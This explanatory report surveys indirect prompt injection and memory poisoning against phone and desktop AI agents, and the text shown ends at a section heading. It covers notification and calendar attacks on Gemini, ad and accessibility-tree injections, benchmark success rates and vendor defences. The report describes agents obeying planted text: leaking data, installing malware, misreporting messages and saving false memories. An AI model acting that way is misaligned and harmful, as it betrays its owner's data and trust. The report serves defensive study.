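# Prompt injection and memory contamination in phone and operating-system agents

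## What is an operating-system-level agent, and why can a message give it orders?

An operating-system-level agent is a program, driven by a large language model, that can read and operate many of the apps on a phone or computer. Its owner states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent opens apps, reads their screens, taps and types until it reaches the goal or gives up. Several companies now ship such agents to consumers. In March 2026, Google's assistant Gemini began operating six Android apps, including Uber and Starbucks. It works on a virtual screen and stops just before checkout so that the user makes the payment. By 12 November, the stable version of Android 17 permitted Gemini to operate 114 apps, according to Siddiqui's *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (2026). A week later, Friedman's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (2026)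 announced a version that navigates apps and websites on Apple computers. In China, ByteDance released the consumer version of its Doubao assistant in September 2026, with the phone-operating function still in beta, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026).

These agents read what their owners read, and much of that comes from other people. A message, web page or advertisement can contain instructions, and the agent may follow them as if its owner had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If hostile text also gets into the notes an agent keeps between tasks, it can affect work the owner requests days later. This is called memory contamination, or memory poisoning.

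### One task through the loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any operation the surrounding software can carry out for the model, such as a tap, a web search or a change to a file.

*Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (Du, Huang et al., 2025) gives an example in which the user asks the agent to email Alice today's meeting notes. The software around the model first assembles an input by combining the user's request with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and in many agents with some remembered facts about the user. Then it observes the phone. Some agents take a screenshot, others read the accessibility tree, which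 is the structured text description of the screen that Android provides for assistive software such as screen readers, and several use both.

From this input, the model produces a structured action, such as opening Contacts or tapping a particular button. As Schmid explains in *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use*, the model only proposes the action. Ordinary program code executes it and sends back the result as a new screenshot. Agents commonly use this screenshot to check whether the last step worked before they choose the next. To email Alice, the agent finds her address in Contacts, gets the text from Notes, then opens the email app to write and send the message.

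The example ends there, but an agent with a lasting memory may also record what it learned, perhaps that this Alice is the colleague who receives the meeting notes. The computer agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep such memories in text files, with long-term lessons separate from daily ones, and load the relevant parts when a new task begins.

Nothing went wrong in this run, but the agent had to look at three apps to complete it. If the inbox was open, the agent also read the subject lines of that morning's emails, and the screenshot would have included any notification that appeared over the Notes app.

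### Two ways to control a phone

Android isolates apps from each other, so an ordinary app cannot press another app's buttons. An agent needs to do this, and developers have found two ways to make it possible.

One way for an agent to control a phone is through interfaces that Android offers for other purposes. The Android Debug Bridge, or ADB, is a developer's tool that can send taps and text to a phone with debugging switched on. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, found it mostly in research frameworks that need a connected PC, such as Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and Tencent's AppAgent. Accessibility services, which need no PC, exist so that people with disabilities can use a phone through screen readers or switches. An app with this access can read the structure of other apps' screens and click, scroll and type in them. Zhipu AI's AutoGLM works this way.

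Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* now bars apps in its Play store from using the accessibility interface to initiate, plan and execute actions autonomously. The policy still allows automation that follows fixed rules written by a person, and it exempts verified tools for people with disabilities. *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025) set 28 January 2026 as the effective date and explained that autonomous use can change settings without permission and get around Android's privacy controls.

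The other way is to make the agent a privileged part of the system. The phone's manufacturer preinstalls it and grants it powers that ordinary apps can't obtain. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) takes as its main example ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant, which captures the screen and injects touch events through private system interfaces. Its permissions are broad enough to be a problem in themselves. According to *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026), the consumer version still works partly by simulating taps, although it also has a protocol that lets other apps refuse screen automation.

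Google's version of the privileged route has more visible limits. *Android Computer Control* describes a framework that only preloaded assistants with a special permission can use. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, and Android allows only one active session at a time. Android asks the user for consent, then runs the apps on a virtual display, where the assistant takes screenshots and simulates taps, swipes and typing. The assistant can hand control back to the user, for example to confirm a transaction.

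Some agents use both routes. Wu and colleagues reverse-engineered nine agents and withheld the names of four, two of which combined accessibility services with simulated input at the operating-system level. The route has a large effect on how much a hijacked agent can reach, but less on whether hostile text reaches the agent, because, as Zou and colleagues argue, both kinds of agent treat the screen as their interface to everything.

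Google also offers AppFunctions, described in *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, which lets an app publish specific functions that an agent can call directly instead of reading the screen. This should reduce the stray text the agent takes in, but a function that returns the contents of a message still passes the sender's words to the model.

Desktop agents run the same loop. The tool Schmid describes uses one model to operate browsers, phones and whole desktops. The agents Pirch and colleagues examined, which resemble the open-source program OpenClaw, can also run shell commands and change local files, so a hijacked agent may do damage without tapping anything on the screen. All four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context.

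### Why text on a screen can act as a command

Du and colleagues express the weakness in a short formula. Let *p* be the prompt, meaning the system prompt together with the user's request. Let *d* be the data that the agent collects from its surroundings, such as a screenshot or the code behind an app's screen. The agent joins the two and passes them to the model *F*, which returns

*F*(*p* ‖ *d*)

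where the double bar means that *d* follows *p* in a single input. The agent then interprets the output as steps to carry out.

The output has to depend on *d*, because the agent can only get Alice's address from the Contacts screen. But *d* may also contain a sentence written as an instruction, and the model computes its output from that sentence too. Nothing in *F* makes the model follow only the instructions in *p*.

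Conventional secure software is designed to keep code and data separate. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces indirect injection to the lack of this separation in language models, where a user's command and a stranger's document are both natural language in the same context window. The context window is the material a model can consider at one time.

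Developers label each part of the model's input with a role tag, which identifies it as system instructions, the user's words, tool output or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) investigates why models follow injected instructions despite these tags. A model processes its input as one stream of tokens, or small units of text, and in earlier experiments, moving instructions from one role to another often did not change the output. This could be because the model misidentifies the role of a passage, or because it identifies the role correctly but fails to apply the priority assigned to it. The paper finds evidence for the first explanation, since the degree of role confusion predicts whether an injection succeeds.

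Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, a guide for Android developers, recommends enclosing outside content in delimiters and instructing the model to disregard any commands inside them. This may well stop crude attempts, but the instruction is itself part of *p* and works only to the extent that the model follows it. Pirch and colleagues make the same point about the security guidance that agent developers write into their prompts, which later text can override because it works only through the model. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* describes delimiters and warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Google's guide also advises developers to give the model as few permissions as possible and to require a person's approval before the app makes a purchase, sends a message or changes a setting.

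The exposure lasts longer than a single step. In Pirch and colleagues' algorithm for the loop, the software keeps a list of messages that starts with the system prompt and the user's request, and it adds each model output and tool result to that list. A hostile sentence from the second screen is therefore still in the input when the model selects its eighth action, unless the software has shortened the list by then.

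### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the manipulative text is in the user's own input, while in an indirect injection it is in outside material the model processes, such as a website or a file. Direct injection matters most where the user and the operator of a system want different things, such as when a customer tries to get a shop's chatbot to break its rules. A phone's owner has little reason to attack the assistant on that phone. Du and colleagues assume a user with good intentions, which is one reason they leave direct injection out of their study.

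A jailbreak is meant to get a model past its safety training so that it produces harmful content, while an injection is meant to replace the model's task. The new task may not be one that safety training covers. For example, people ask assistants to email phone numbers every day, so a model that reliably refuses to explain how to build a weapon can still email a number to the wrong person.

Researchers distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection in slightly different ways. Zou and colleagues call a malicious user's role-play prompts direct jailbreaking, while *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* counts a jailbreak as prompt injection if it impersonates a role with higher privileges.

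### The confused deputy

An injected agent is what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that somebody tricks into using it for them. An email can't open the Contacts app, but the agent that reads the email can, because the user gave it access to both. In one attack that Du and colleagues tested, an email directs the agent from Gmail to Contacts, where it uses permissions it already has to look up the number of the user's father and send it back by email.

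Zou and colleagues point out that mobile operating systems have no standard way for an agent to identify itself, so an app cannot tell whether a tap came from a person or a program. They add that an agent's permissions are not limited to what its task requires, so an agent asked to summarise some text can still press any button and reach any web address.

Du and colleagues use the phrase "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make this dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside. Phones meet all three because they hold contacts, photos, locations and one-time passcodes, display advertisements and messages from strangers, and are largely meant for sending things to other people. Removing any one condition makes data theft by this method much harder. An attacker has no way to instruct an agent that reads nothing a stranger can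 influence, and whatever the agent reads stays on the phone if it cannot send anything.

The trifecta describes data theft better than other kinds of damage. An agent that deletes its owner's files on a stranger's instructions does harm even though no private data leaves the device. Untrusted content and the authority to act are enough for such an attack.

### Memory, and the vocabulary for tracing data

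An agent's task memory records the current job, including the steps so far, the results of tools and the conversation with the user. Lasting memory remains after the job ends and may hold preferences, facts about people or lessons from earlier mistakes. Pirch and colleagues call the two ephemeral and persistent state, and they warn that material can move from one to the other. This often happens during compaction, when the agent condenses its memory as the context window fills up. A false statement from a web page may survive compaction, and the agent may then treat it as fact.

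Lasting memory can also move a hostile sentence from *d* to *p*. In the algorithm of Pirch and colleagues, the software builds the system prompt partly from retrieved memories, so a sentence that appeared on a screen during one task can return in the system prompt during another. Role tags don't help then, because they now mark the sentence as trusted. Zou and colleagues note that agents often store long-term memory without integrity checks, and they give the example of a false entry about which bank the user prefers.

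Such a system may draw on many kinds of personal data. With the user's permission, Doubao searches photos, text messages, notes, recordings, contacts and the calendar, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *新“豆包手机”发布，手机终于要自己干活了* (2026). Users can also tell it what to remember. A memory the user dictates is a safer starting point than one an agent extracts from what it reads, but a search through text messages can still bring strangers' words into *d*, even if the messaging app stays closed.

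Researchers use terms from information-flow tracking to describe how data moves through an agent. A source is a point where data enters, such as an inbox or a web page. A sink is a point where data has an effect, such as a payment, a sent message or a network request. A taint label records the origin of a piece of data. The system also applies the label to whatever it derives from that data, under rules that differ between designs. Integrity taint marks data that must not direct the agent's actions, and confidentiality taint marks private data that must not leak.

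In the task for Alice, the meeting notes would carry confidentiality taint, and an unknown sender's email in the same inbox would carry integrity taint. Sending is the sink, so it is the natural place for a check. The check would let the notes go to Alice, as the user asked, but not to an address that the unknown sender supplied. TaintDroid, an earlier research system, similarly tracks private data through Android apps. Zou and colleagues argue that without an equivalent for agents, nobody can verify whether the contents of a private note have ended up in a public email.

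### Who the attacker is

Research on these attacks usually assumes that the attacker can do little more than send content. In Du and colleagues' study, the attacker can reach the agent through advertisements, notifications, embedded web pages, emails and messages, but cannot control the operating system or alter the model. The study also assumes that the phone has not been compromised and that neither the user nor the app developers are malicious. Pirch and colleagues make similar assumptions for computer agents. Their attacker can reach the agent only through communication channels or the files, websites and add-on skills it uses, but also knows its code and default settings because the agents they study are open source.

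Even within these limits, some routes are harder for an attacker than others. An attacker who uses an advertisement must get a malicious advertising component into an app, and one who uses an embedded page must control part of that page. Sending a message requires only the victim's contact details, and chat notifications have already been used to take control of Google's phone assistant.

Other published attacks assume that the attacker has more access. Wu and colleagues assume the victim has already installed a harmless-looking app, possibly with permission to draw over other apps. One demonstration by Zou and colleagues, against a version of Doubao that preceded the consumer release, requires an installed app with both overlay and accessibility privileges. The app puts a false notice on the agent's virtual screen, where the user never sees it. Both scenarios are plausible, since people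 do install malicious apps. But a high success rate for an attacker who already has software on the phone is little evidence of what a stranger with only a phone number could do.

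## How did chat notifications take control of Google's phone assistant?

The attack through chat notifications grew out of an earlier one that used calendar invitations. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three versions of Gemini: the web app, the mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They placed instructions in the title or subject line of an invitation, email or shared document sent to the target account. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as which meetings were coming up. Gemini then fetched the calendar, and the attacker's title entered the model's input along with the real events.

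The attacker needed little more than the victim's email address. The invitation also had to appear in the victim's calendar, and Google Calendar can be set to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The researchers expected most people to keep the default setting, and noted that a spouse, a colleague or a former friend may already count as a known sender.

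### What an invitation could do

Gemini's assistants used a central model, the orchestrator, to pass jobs to specialised agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. Google had separated these agents so that only the orchestrator could start one, and each agent's working context was isolated. But agents had to return their results to the orchestrator, and the Calendar agent's results included the event title written by the attacker. Once the orchestrator had read the title, it could influence which agent ran next. This let the attacker operate a boiler through a calendar entry, although the Calendar agent had no access to the heating.

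The team also made Google Assistant read abusive text aloud, deleted a calendar event and opened the windows of a flat. On Android, where Gemini can launch other apps, they estimated the phone's location through its browser, started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. They ran all of these attacks on their own accounts.

Nassi and colleagues count 14 scenarios but did not test all of them. They did not repeat the planting of false information in the long-term memory of Gemini's web app, because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already done it. They extrapolated another scenario, a computer worm that would email itself to a victim's contacts, from their demonstration of extracting an email's subject line.

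They rated ten of the 14 attacks as high risk or worse. (The paper gives the share as 73%, but ten of 14 is 71%.) The rating combines impact with likelihood, following a method adapted from a car-industry security standard. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, timing, prior knowledge, preparation time and what the user has to do. For most of the attacks, the paper's text gives scores of 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". The score therefore describes how little an attacker needs rather than a measured chance of success.

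### Google's first response

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy mitigations. In June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five defences, in addition to training Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks:

- Classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models, look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter out what they detect.
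- Extra instructions around the content remind Gemini to stick to the user's task.
- A sanitiser blocks external images and removes suspicious links.
- Some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, can require the user's confirmation.
- A notice informs the user when a defence has stopped something. According to Google's guidance for Workspace administrators, it reports either a blocked security risk or the exclusion of some content.

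These defences fail in different ways. The reminders, like the warnings Google advises app developers to write into their prompts, work only if the model follows them. A classifier works separately from the model it protects, but it may miss attacks that differ from its training examples. Confirmation works only if the user understands what they are approving.

Google also supplied a statement for the researchers' paper, thanking them and saying that it had deployed its defences to all users before publication. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product. In a longer response, Google said that its testers had rerun the original prompts along with many variations and found that the defences held. That is good evidence that the defences stop the reported attacks and close variants, but weaker evidence that they would stop an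 attack of a different design.

Nassi and colleagues estimated that an attacker facing the defences they recommended, which overlap with Google's, would need considerable AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and perhaps several months. On those assumptions, they lowered the likelihood of every class of attack to "unlikely". Their paper appeared in August 2025. On 17 August one of its three authors, Or Yair, reported that he had found a way around Google's new defences by trial and error. Google had not deployed exactly the set they recommended, so his bypass doesn't refute the estimate, but it does suggest that they overestimated how difficult a bypass would be.

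### From invitations to notifications

Yair, who leads a research team at the security company SafeBreach, describes the second attack in the company's *Gemini’s Secret Affair*, published on 3 June 2026. The attack involves Utilities, the part of Gemini that sets alarms, opens apps, and reads and replies to notifications. According to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*, Utilities works automatically with Gemini on Android, although some functions need further permissions and the user can disconnect it.

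Yair found that Gemini's tool for reading notifications put their text into its context, where it could act as instructions. An attack could therefore arrive through any app that could notify the phone, including WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger and SMS. The Hacker News pointed out that the victim did not need a malicious app installed.

The user still had to ask Gemini to read the notifications. People often do this when they can't look at the phone, and SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes driving as a particular concern. A voice assistant also opens the microphone whenever it asks a question, so a conversation can last several turns without the user seeing the screen.

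Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* lists reading message notifications and controlling most smart devices among the things Gemini can do on a locked phone. The same program therefore reads strangers' texts and controls devices in the owner's home, which is an example of the confused deputy problem.

### False messages from real people

For the simplest effect, Gemini only had to speak. Yair made it announce a message that nobody had sent and attribute it to a real contact. In his example, the user hears that a colleague wants research documents uploaded to a shared folder. In another version, the attacker didn't know any of the victim's contacts' names, and Gemini attributed the false message to someone whose real notification was waiting on the phone.

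SafeBreach argues that the second version would let an attacker target millions of people without researching any of them. Nobody has tested that, but the reasoning about preparation is sound, because the attacker can send everyone the same message. A person who checks the phone can compare what Gemini read out with the notifications, but someone who is driving hears a familiar name from an assistant they use every day and has much less reason to doubt it.

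Restricting the agent's tools would not prevent this kind of harm, because Gemini only has to misreport what is in the notifications, and the user then performs the damaging step.

### Actions the user had not agreed to

Getting Gemini to use its tools was harder. Google's changes after the calendar research had blocked the earlier method, and Gemini refused every time Yair tried to repeat it. He then found another method, in which the system recorded approval for something other than what the user thought they were approving. This mismatch was enough to bring back most of the 2025 effects.

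Gemini again operated connected devices in the home, including windows. It also opened web addresses, which can reveal a phone's approximate location and start a download. In another demonstration, it launched Zoom, joined a meeting and streamed the user's video. Yair simulated one step of this attack by setting up the test phone so that a local server stood in for SafeBreach's public website. The demonstration still shows what Gemini would do when it received a particular response.

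### A false memory that follows the account

The calendar attack had failed to save anything in Gemini's long-term memory or to schedule recurring actions. Yair suspected that Google guarded these features more strictly than others. With the new method, he got Gemini to store the user's name as "Danny" and, in a separate demonstration, to create a task that would read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm.

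A wrong name is harmless, which is presumably why Yair chose it. But Nassi and colleagues had already described a possible entry that would make Gemini promote a particular investment in later conversations. The scheduled task is more worrying in itself because it gives the assistant regular access to private messages without a new request from the user. SafeBreach does not report that the task sent those messages to anyone.

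The false memory could spread to other devices because Gemini keeps its long-term memory with the user's Google account. An entry made after a notification on the phone is therefore available when the same person uses Gemini on a tablet, a computer or a smart speaker. According to The Hacker News, the notification feature exists only on Android, not in the web version or on iPhones. Devices without the feature could still load the false memory, even though they could not have received the attack themselves.

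Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) reports that the researchers poisoned Gemini's memory across every device on the account. SafeBreach demonstrates the saved entry but describes its spread to other devices only as something this made possible. That inference is strong, given where the memory is stored. Blocking later notifications does not remove an entry Gemini has already saved, so the memory has to be cleaned separately.

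### The fix

SafeBreach reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025, and Google acknowledged the report. According to SafeBreach, Google confirmed on 14 November, 89 days after the report, that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks. SafeBreach published the details more than six months after that confirmation.

Google made the change on its own servers, so users had no update to install. The flaw has no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Jungco (2026), in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, reports that the researchers found no evidence of real-world use, though an outside company has a limited view of what happens on other people's phones. Users who want to close the channel altogether can disconnect Utilities or withdraw the Google app's permission to read and control notifications,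 but they then lose the feature.

### A flawed architecture, or a defence that needs upkeep?

SafeBreach argues that the architecture is at fault because one model receives both the system's instructions and outside material, so an attacker only has to look legitimate enough to get past the safeguards. Yair told the news site Dark Reading, in remarks that Jungco quotes, that "all external input is a potential instruction". SafeBreach considers fixes for individual attacks insufficient and wants companies to rethink how their assistants handle trust, context and permissions across channels.

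Google published its fullest recent statement of its position, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), after the fix but before SafeBreach's publication. Gavish does not discuss the notification attack, but he concedes that a company cannot solve indirect injection once and then leave it. In the cycle he describes, Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated testing, outside researchers and public reports, reproduces them, and generates variants. It uses the variants to retrain its classifiers, revise the instructions that guide its language-model defences, and make Gemini itself better at ignoring planted commands. A central policy engine controls confirmation requirements, link checks and rules about which tools may follow one another, so staff can change them quickly without retraining a model.

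Gavish reports that this work has lowered the success rate of attacks, but he gives no rate from before or after. The only percentage in his post is a 75% boost in generating synthetic data, which is used for testing. He does describe a sensible way to measure a defence, by simulating the same attacks on Workspace apps with the defence on and then off.

Neither account treats the problem as solved, but they differ over whether it is acceptable to repair the layers after each new attack. The record of 2025 partly supports each side. Google's first set of changes completely stopped the known method when Yair tried it, and its second response took less than three months, with no known victims. But the first set failed against a new method within weeks of the calendar paper's publication, and the second fix, another improvement to a classifier, left one model reading both the owner's requests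 and strangers' messages. SafeBreach therefore better explains why a new bypass was available, though it has not tested an alternative design and so has not shown how much a redesign would help or how much convenience users would lose.

The demonstrations also don't show how often such an attack would work. SafeBreach writes that attackers can "reliably" use notifications this way, but it doesn't give the number of trials or break down the results by phone or Gemini version. The only rate it reports is that the older method failed every time, and it doesn't say how many attempts that covers. To measure a success rate, researchers would need to repeat the same attack many times under fixed conditions, preferably with more than one team. The tests also predate March 2026, when Gemini began to operate other apps through their screens, so the assistant tested could do less than the current one.

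## How often do planted instructions work, and do newer models resist them?

SafeBreach showed that a chat notification could take over a phone assistant, but measuring how often such attacks work takes many trials under fixed conditions. Du and colleagues ran such trials in 2025 on eight research agents for Android. They tried eight attacks on each agent, repeated each one ten times, and also gave the agents harmless versions of the tasks. They report over 2,000 trials in their abstract but 1,880 test cases in their description of the experiment.

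### Eight agents and eight attacks

The shortest attack only requires the agent to tap a fraudulent advertisement. The longest takes eight steps and three switches between apps, and ends with the agent emailing details of the phone's Wi-Fi network to the attacker. In every trial, the researchers recorded whether the hostile text entered the agent's input, whether the agent's reasoning included a harmful step, and whether the agent completed the whole attack. If an agent downloaded malware but didn't install it, they counted the attack as a failure.

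The percentages below add up the counts in the paper's main results table. Each attack had 80 trials, ten for each agent.

| Attack | Agent planned a harmful step | Agent completed the attack | Agents that completed it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap a fraudulent advertisement | 94% | 94% | 8 |
| Type the user's note into a fake page | 80% | 59% | 7 |
| Type a password into a fake login page | 76% | 51% | 6 |
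| Install a malicious app from Google Play | 39% | 30% | 4 |
| Install malware from outside the store | 48% | 19% | 2 |
| Forward a one-time passcode | 26% | 11% | 1 |
| Send out details of the wifi network | 20% | 11% | 1 |
| Send out a contact's phone number | 21% | 9% | 1 |

(The paper's discussion gives an average of 46% for the fake note page, which doesn't match its own counts.)

Short attacks worked far more often than long ones. The agents may have recognised the long ones as attacks and rejected them, or they may have been unable to carry them out. The harmless versions help to distinguish between these explanations.

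In the passcode attack, for example, the harmless task was to reply to messages. AutoDroid failed this task in all ten trials and never reached the hostile message when attacked, so the attack's failure is no evidence that AutoDroid resists injection. T3A completed the harmless task every time, and in all ten attack trials it had the hostile text in its input but never planned to follow it, which is much better evidence of resistance. M3A also completed the harmless task every time, but in seven of its ten attack trials it planned to do what the attacker wanted. It then got stuck, typically after finding the passcode but before forwarding it.

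M3A's results also show a limit of pairing an attack with a harmless test. Replying to a message is easier than fetching a code from another app, so an agent can pass the harmless test and still lack the skills the attack requires. The researchers knew M3A had accepted the attacker's goal only because they had also recorded its reasoning.

Mobile-Agent-E was the only agent to complete any of the last three attacks in the table, succeeding in 25 of 30 trials. It also completed every harmless task. The averages for those attacks are therefore low mostly because the other agents could not work well across apps. The averages would probably rise if those agents became more capable without becoming harder to fool.

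Warnings from Chrome and Android did little to stop the capable agents from installing the malware. An agent had to dismiss Chrome's warning about a harmful download and then accept Android's installation prompt. Mobile-Agent-E did this in nine of ten trials and AppAgent in six. M3A and SeeAct planned to install the malware in 18 of their 20 combined trials but never finished, often because they tapped an advertisement on the download page or missed a small button.

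### The same attack through six channels

The 94% rate for fraudulent advertisements applies only to interstitials, the full-screen ads that interrupt an app during use. Du and colleagues also tried other ways of diverting an agent that was writing a note. Banner ads worked in 65% of trials, web pages embedded in an app in 63%, and ads shown when an app opens in 31%. Email messages worked in 13% and WhatsApp messages in 11%.

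According to the paper's abstract, fraudulent ads succeed "with over 80% reliability", but the introduction gives a rate of more than 60% across most agents. Neither figure shows how much the result can depend on the ad's format. AutoDroid tapped nine of ten interstitials but none of the ten banners. The researchers suggest that interstitials work well because they fill the screen and appear mid-task, whereas an agent that has just opened an app is still closely following the user's request.

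The agents differed even more in how often they obeyed messages, though the averages don't show it. Mobile-Agent-E obeyed the email in seven of ten trials and the WhatsApp message in nine. The other seven agents together obeyed three of 70 emails and none of the 70 WhatsApp messages. The chance of success for a stranger with only a phone number therefore depended almost entirely on which agent the victim used.

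Ten trials are also too few to show that an agent is safe. An attack that works 26% of the time would still fail all ten trials in about one experiment out of 20.

The researchers ran the advertisement attack on M3A with four different language models to see how much the underlying model mattered. It succeeded in eight of ten trials with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, seven with Llama 4 Maverick and none with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They concluded that Gemini was failing to use the text on the screen at all, because it also ignored harmless on-screen advice to follow the user's instructions. They found no sign in its reasoning that it had refused the attack.

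### Newer models and other ways in

Newer models have since replaced all four. Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested more recent models, each reaching the agent in a different way. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined content that people cannot see on a screen. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in notifications, web pages, contacts and other material that agents read largely through Android's accessibility data. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted each attack to the route an agent took through its task.

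| Study | Models | What the attacker needs | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main visibility test | GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4V, Qwen3-VL-Plus, AutoGLM-Phone | A malicious app that can draw over other apps | The model reads near-invisible text | 18 to 20 of 20 trials |
| Deivasigamani and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, each in two agent frameworks | Control of some content the agent reads, in some cases through an installed app | The agent looks up the phone's build number and reveals it | 15% to 82%, with five trials per setting |
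| Jin and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, alone and with a smaller model; GUI-Owl 1.5 8B | Control of a message or post, or a repackaged app, plus practice on the agent | A program confirms the harmful result, or the agent accepts a fake dialog | 85% to 86%, with up to 15 evaluations per task |

The percentages can't be compared directly because each study measured something different. Zhang and colleagues used a neutral sentence in their visibility test, so they measured whether a model could read the text, not whether an agent would obey it. Even so, the result weakens the safeguard of having a user watch the agent work, because the user can't spot an instruction that only the agent can see. All five agent frameworks they tested also read text in the corners of a screenshot, where the phone's rounded display hides it from the owner.

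In another of their tests, which came closer to a complete attack, the user asked the agent to log in to WeChat, and a malicious app with accessibility access covered the real login page with its own. All five agents entered the credentials in all 20 trials. The fake page needed no instruction that conflicted with the user's request, so a defence that only looks for planted commands would have nothing to detect.

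Deivasigamani and colleagues measured how often agents followed planted instructions, but mostly with a harmless goal. In most of their attacks, the agent had to leave its task, find the build number in Settings and include it in its answer, without sending anything off the phone. Attacks that also had to send out private data might succeed less often.

Their highest overall attack success rate was 82%, for the MobileRun framework with Gemma 4, and their lowest was 15%, for Mobile-Use with Qwen 3.6. The researchers consider Mobile-Use the more robust framework overall, but the two averages cover different tests. MobileRun also faced an attack through a poisoned guidance document that it loads when planning, which succeeded in all 20 trials. Its average includes settings without screenshots, whereas Mobile-Use always had them.

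A fairer comparison uses only the eight shared attacks and MobileRun's most similar setting, which combines planning with screenshots. With Gemma, the attacks succeeded on average 58% of the time against MobileRun and 75% against Mobile-Use. With Qwen, the rates were 45% and 15%. Mobile-Use was safer with Qwen and apparently more vulnerable with Gemma, although each figure comes from only 40 trials. The combination of model and framework mattered more than the framework alone.

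Mobile-Use with Qwen, the safest combination, completed the attacker's task in six of 40 trials and took at least one unauthorised step towards it in 11. Counting only completed attacks would miss the five trials in which the agent started the task but didn't finish it.

Placing instructions in the accessibility tree but not on the visible screen was among the more reliable methods. In MobileRun, it succeeded in 95% of trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen. It still worked in all ten Gemma trials and six of the ten Qwen trials in which the agent also received screenshots and could have noticed that the text was missing from them.

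### Why notification results differ so much

Instructions planted in notifications worked in 80% of trials with Gemma in both frameworks. With Qwen they worked in 25% of MobileRun trials and none of the Mobile-Use trials. Du and colleagues found a rate of 11% for WhatsApp, but the channel alone doesn't easily explain the difference, and the user's request also differed. Du's message interrupted agents that were writing a note, whereas Deivasigamani's agents had been asked to review recent notifications, so reading the hostile text was part of their task.

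The request may not explain the whole gap, because the models also differ. But that explanation fits the attack on Gemini, which required the user to ask the assistant to read the notifications aloud. Jin and colleagues left notifications out of their tests because the banners disappear quickly and have little room for text. This is reasonable when a notification only interrupts a task, but it underestimates the risk when the user asks for a summary of notifications.

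### Attacks that follow the agent's route

A test can also make an agent look safe by accident. If researchers plant an instruction in an email and the agent finds what it needs without opening that email, a fixed test records a failed attack even though the agent never saw the instruction.

Jin and colleagues measured how often agents miss planted text, using 83 attack cases across 12 apps. When a security expert chose the text's location in advance, the agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in 13% of cases. GUI-Owl, a small model that can run on a phone, missed it in 23%, partly because it was worse at navigating. The researchers' system, MobileProbe, tracks each agent as it performs the task and chooses a page on its route. This reduced the misses to 5% for Gemini and 6% for GUI-Owl. Some remained because an agent doesn't always take the same route twice.

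MobileProbe then improves the wording. It tries several versions on the agent, uses another language model to judge how far the agent followed each one, and rewrites the most promising. It stops when an attack succeeds or after 15 evaluations.

To compare MobileProbe with simpler methods, the researchers placed every method's text at the locations MobileProbe had chosen. Fixed templates from earlier benchmarks succeeded in 7% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35% with the small model GUI-Owl. MobileProbe succeeded in 85% of cases with both, so Gemini's advantage on the fixed templates disappeared when the attacker could revise the text.

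Part of the increase comes from having more tries, since the fixed templates were not revised after failures. An older automated method that was also allowed 15 tries reached 57% with Gemini, so repeated feedback probably accounts for much of the gain and MobileProbe's method for the rest.

Attacks that added something to the user's task succeeded in 85% to 92% of cases, while attacks meant to make the task fail succeeded in 75% to 81%. Jin and colleagues' explanation is that an attempt to stop the task directly conflicts with the user's request, while an extra step does not. Users who judge an agent by whether it finished the job could miss an attack, because a hijacked agent may finish the job and do something else as well.

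The 85% figure is for a well-prepared attacker. MobileProbe has access to the agent's complete run and can test attacks on the same task beforehand, whereas a stranger would have to guess what the victim will ask for. An attacker could buy the same phone to practise on, but could not reproduce the victim's inbox exactly. The figure also combines two kinds of attack. Fake dialogs require the user to have installed a repackaged app, and a tap on the accept button counted as success. Hostile text in ordinary messages and posts requires no such app, and succeeded 78% to 82% of the time.

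### Doubao and a phishing link

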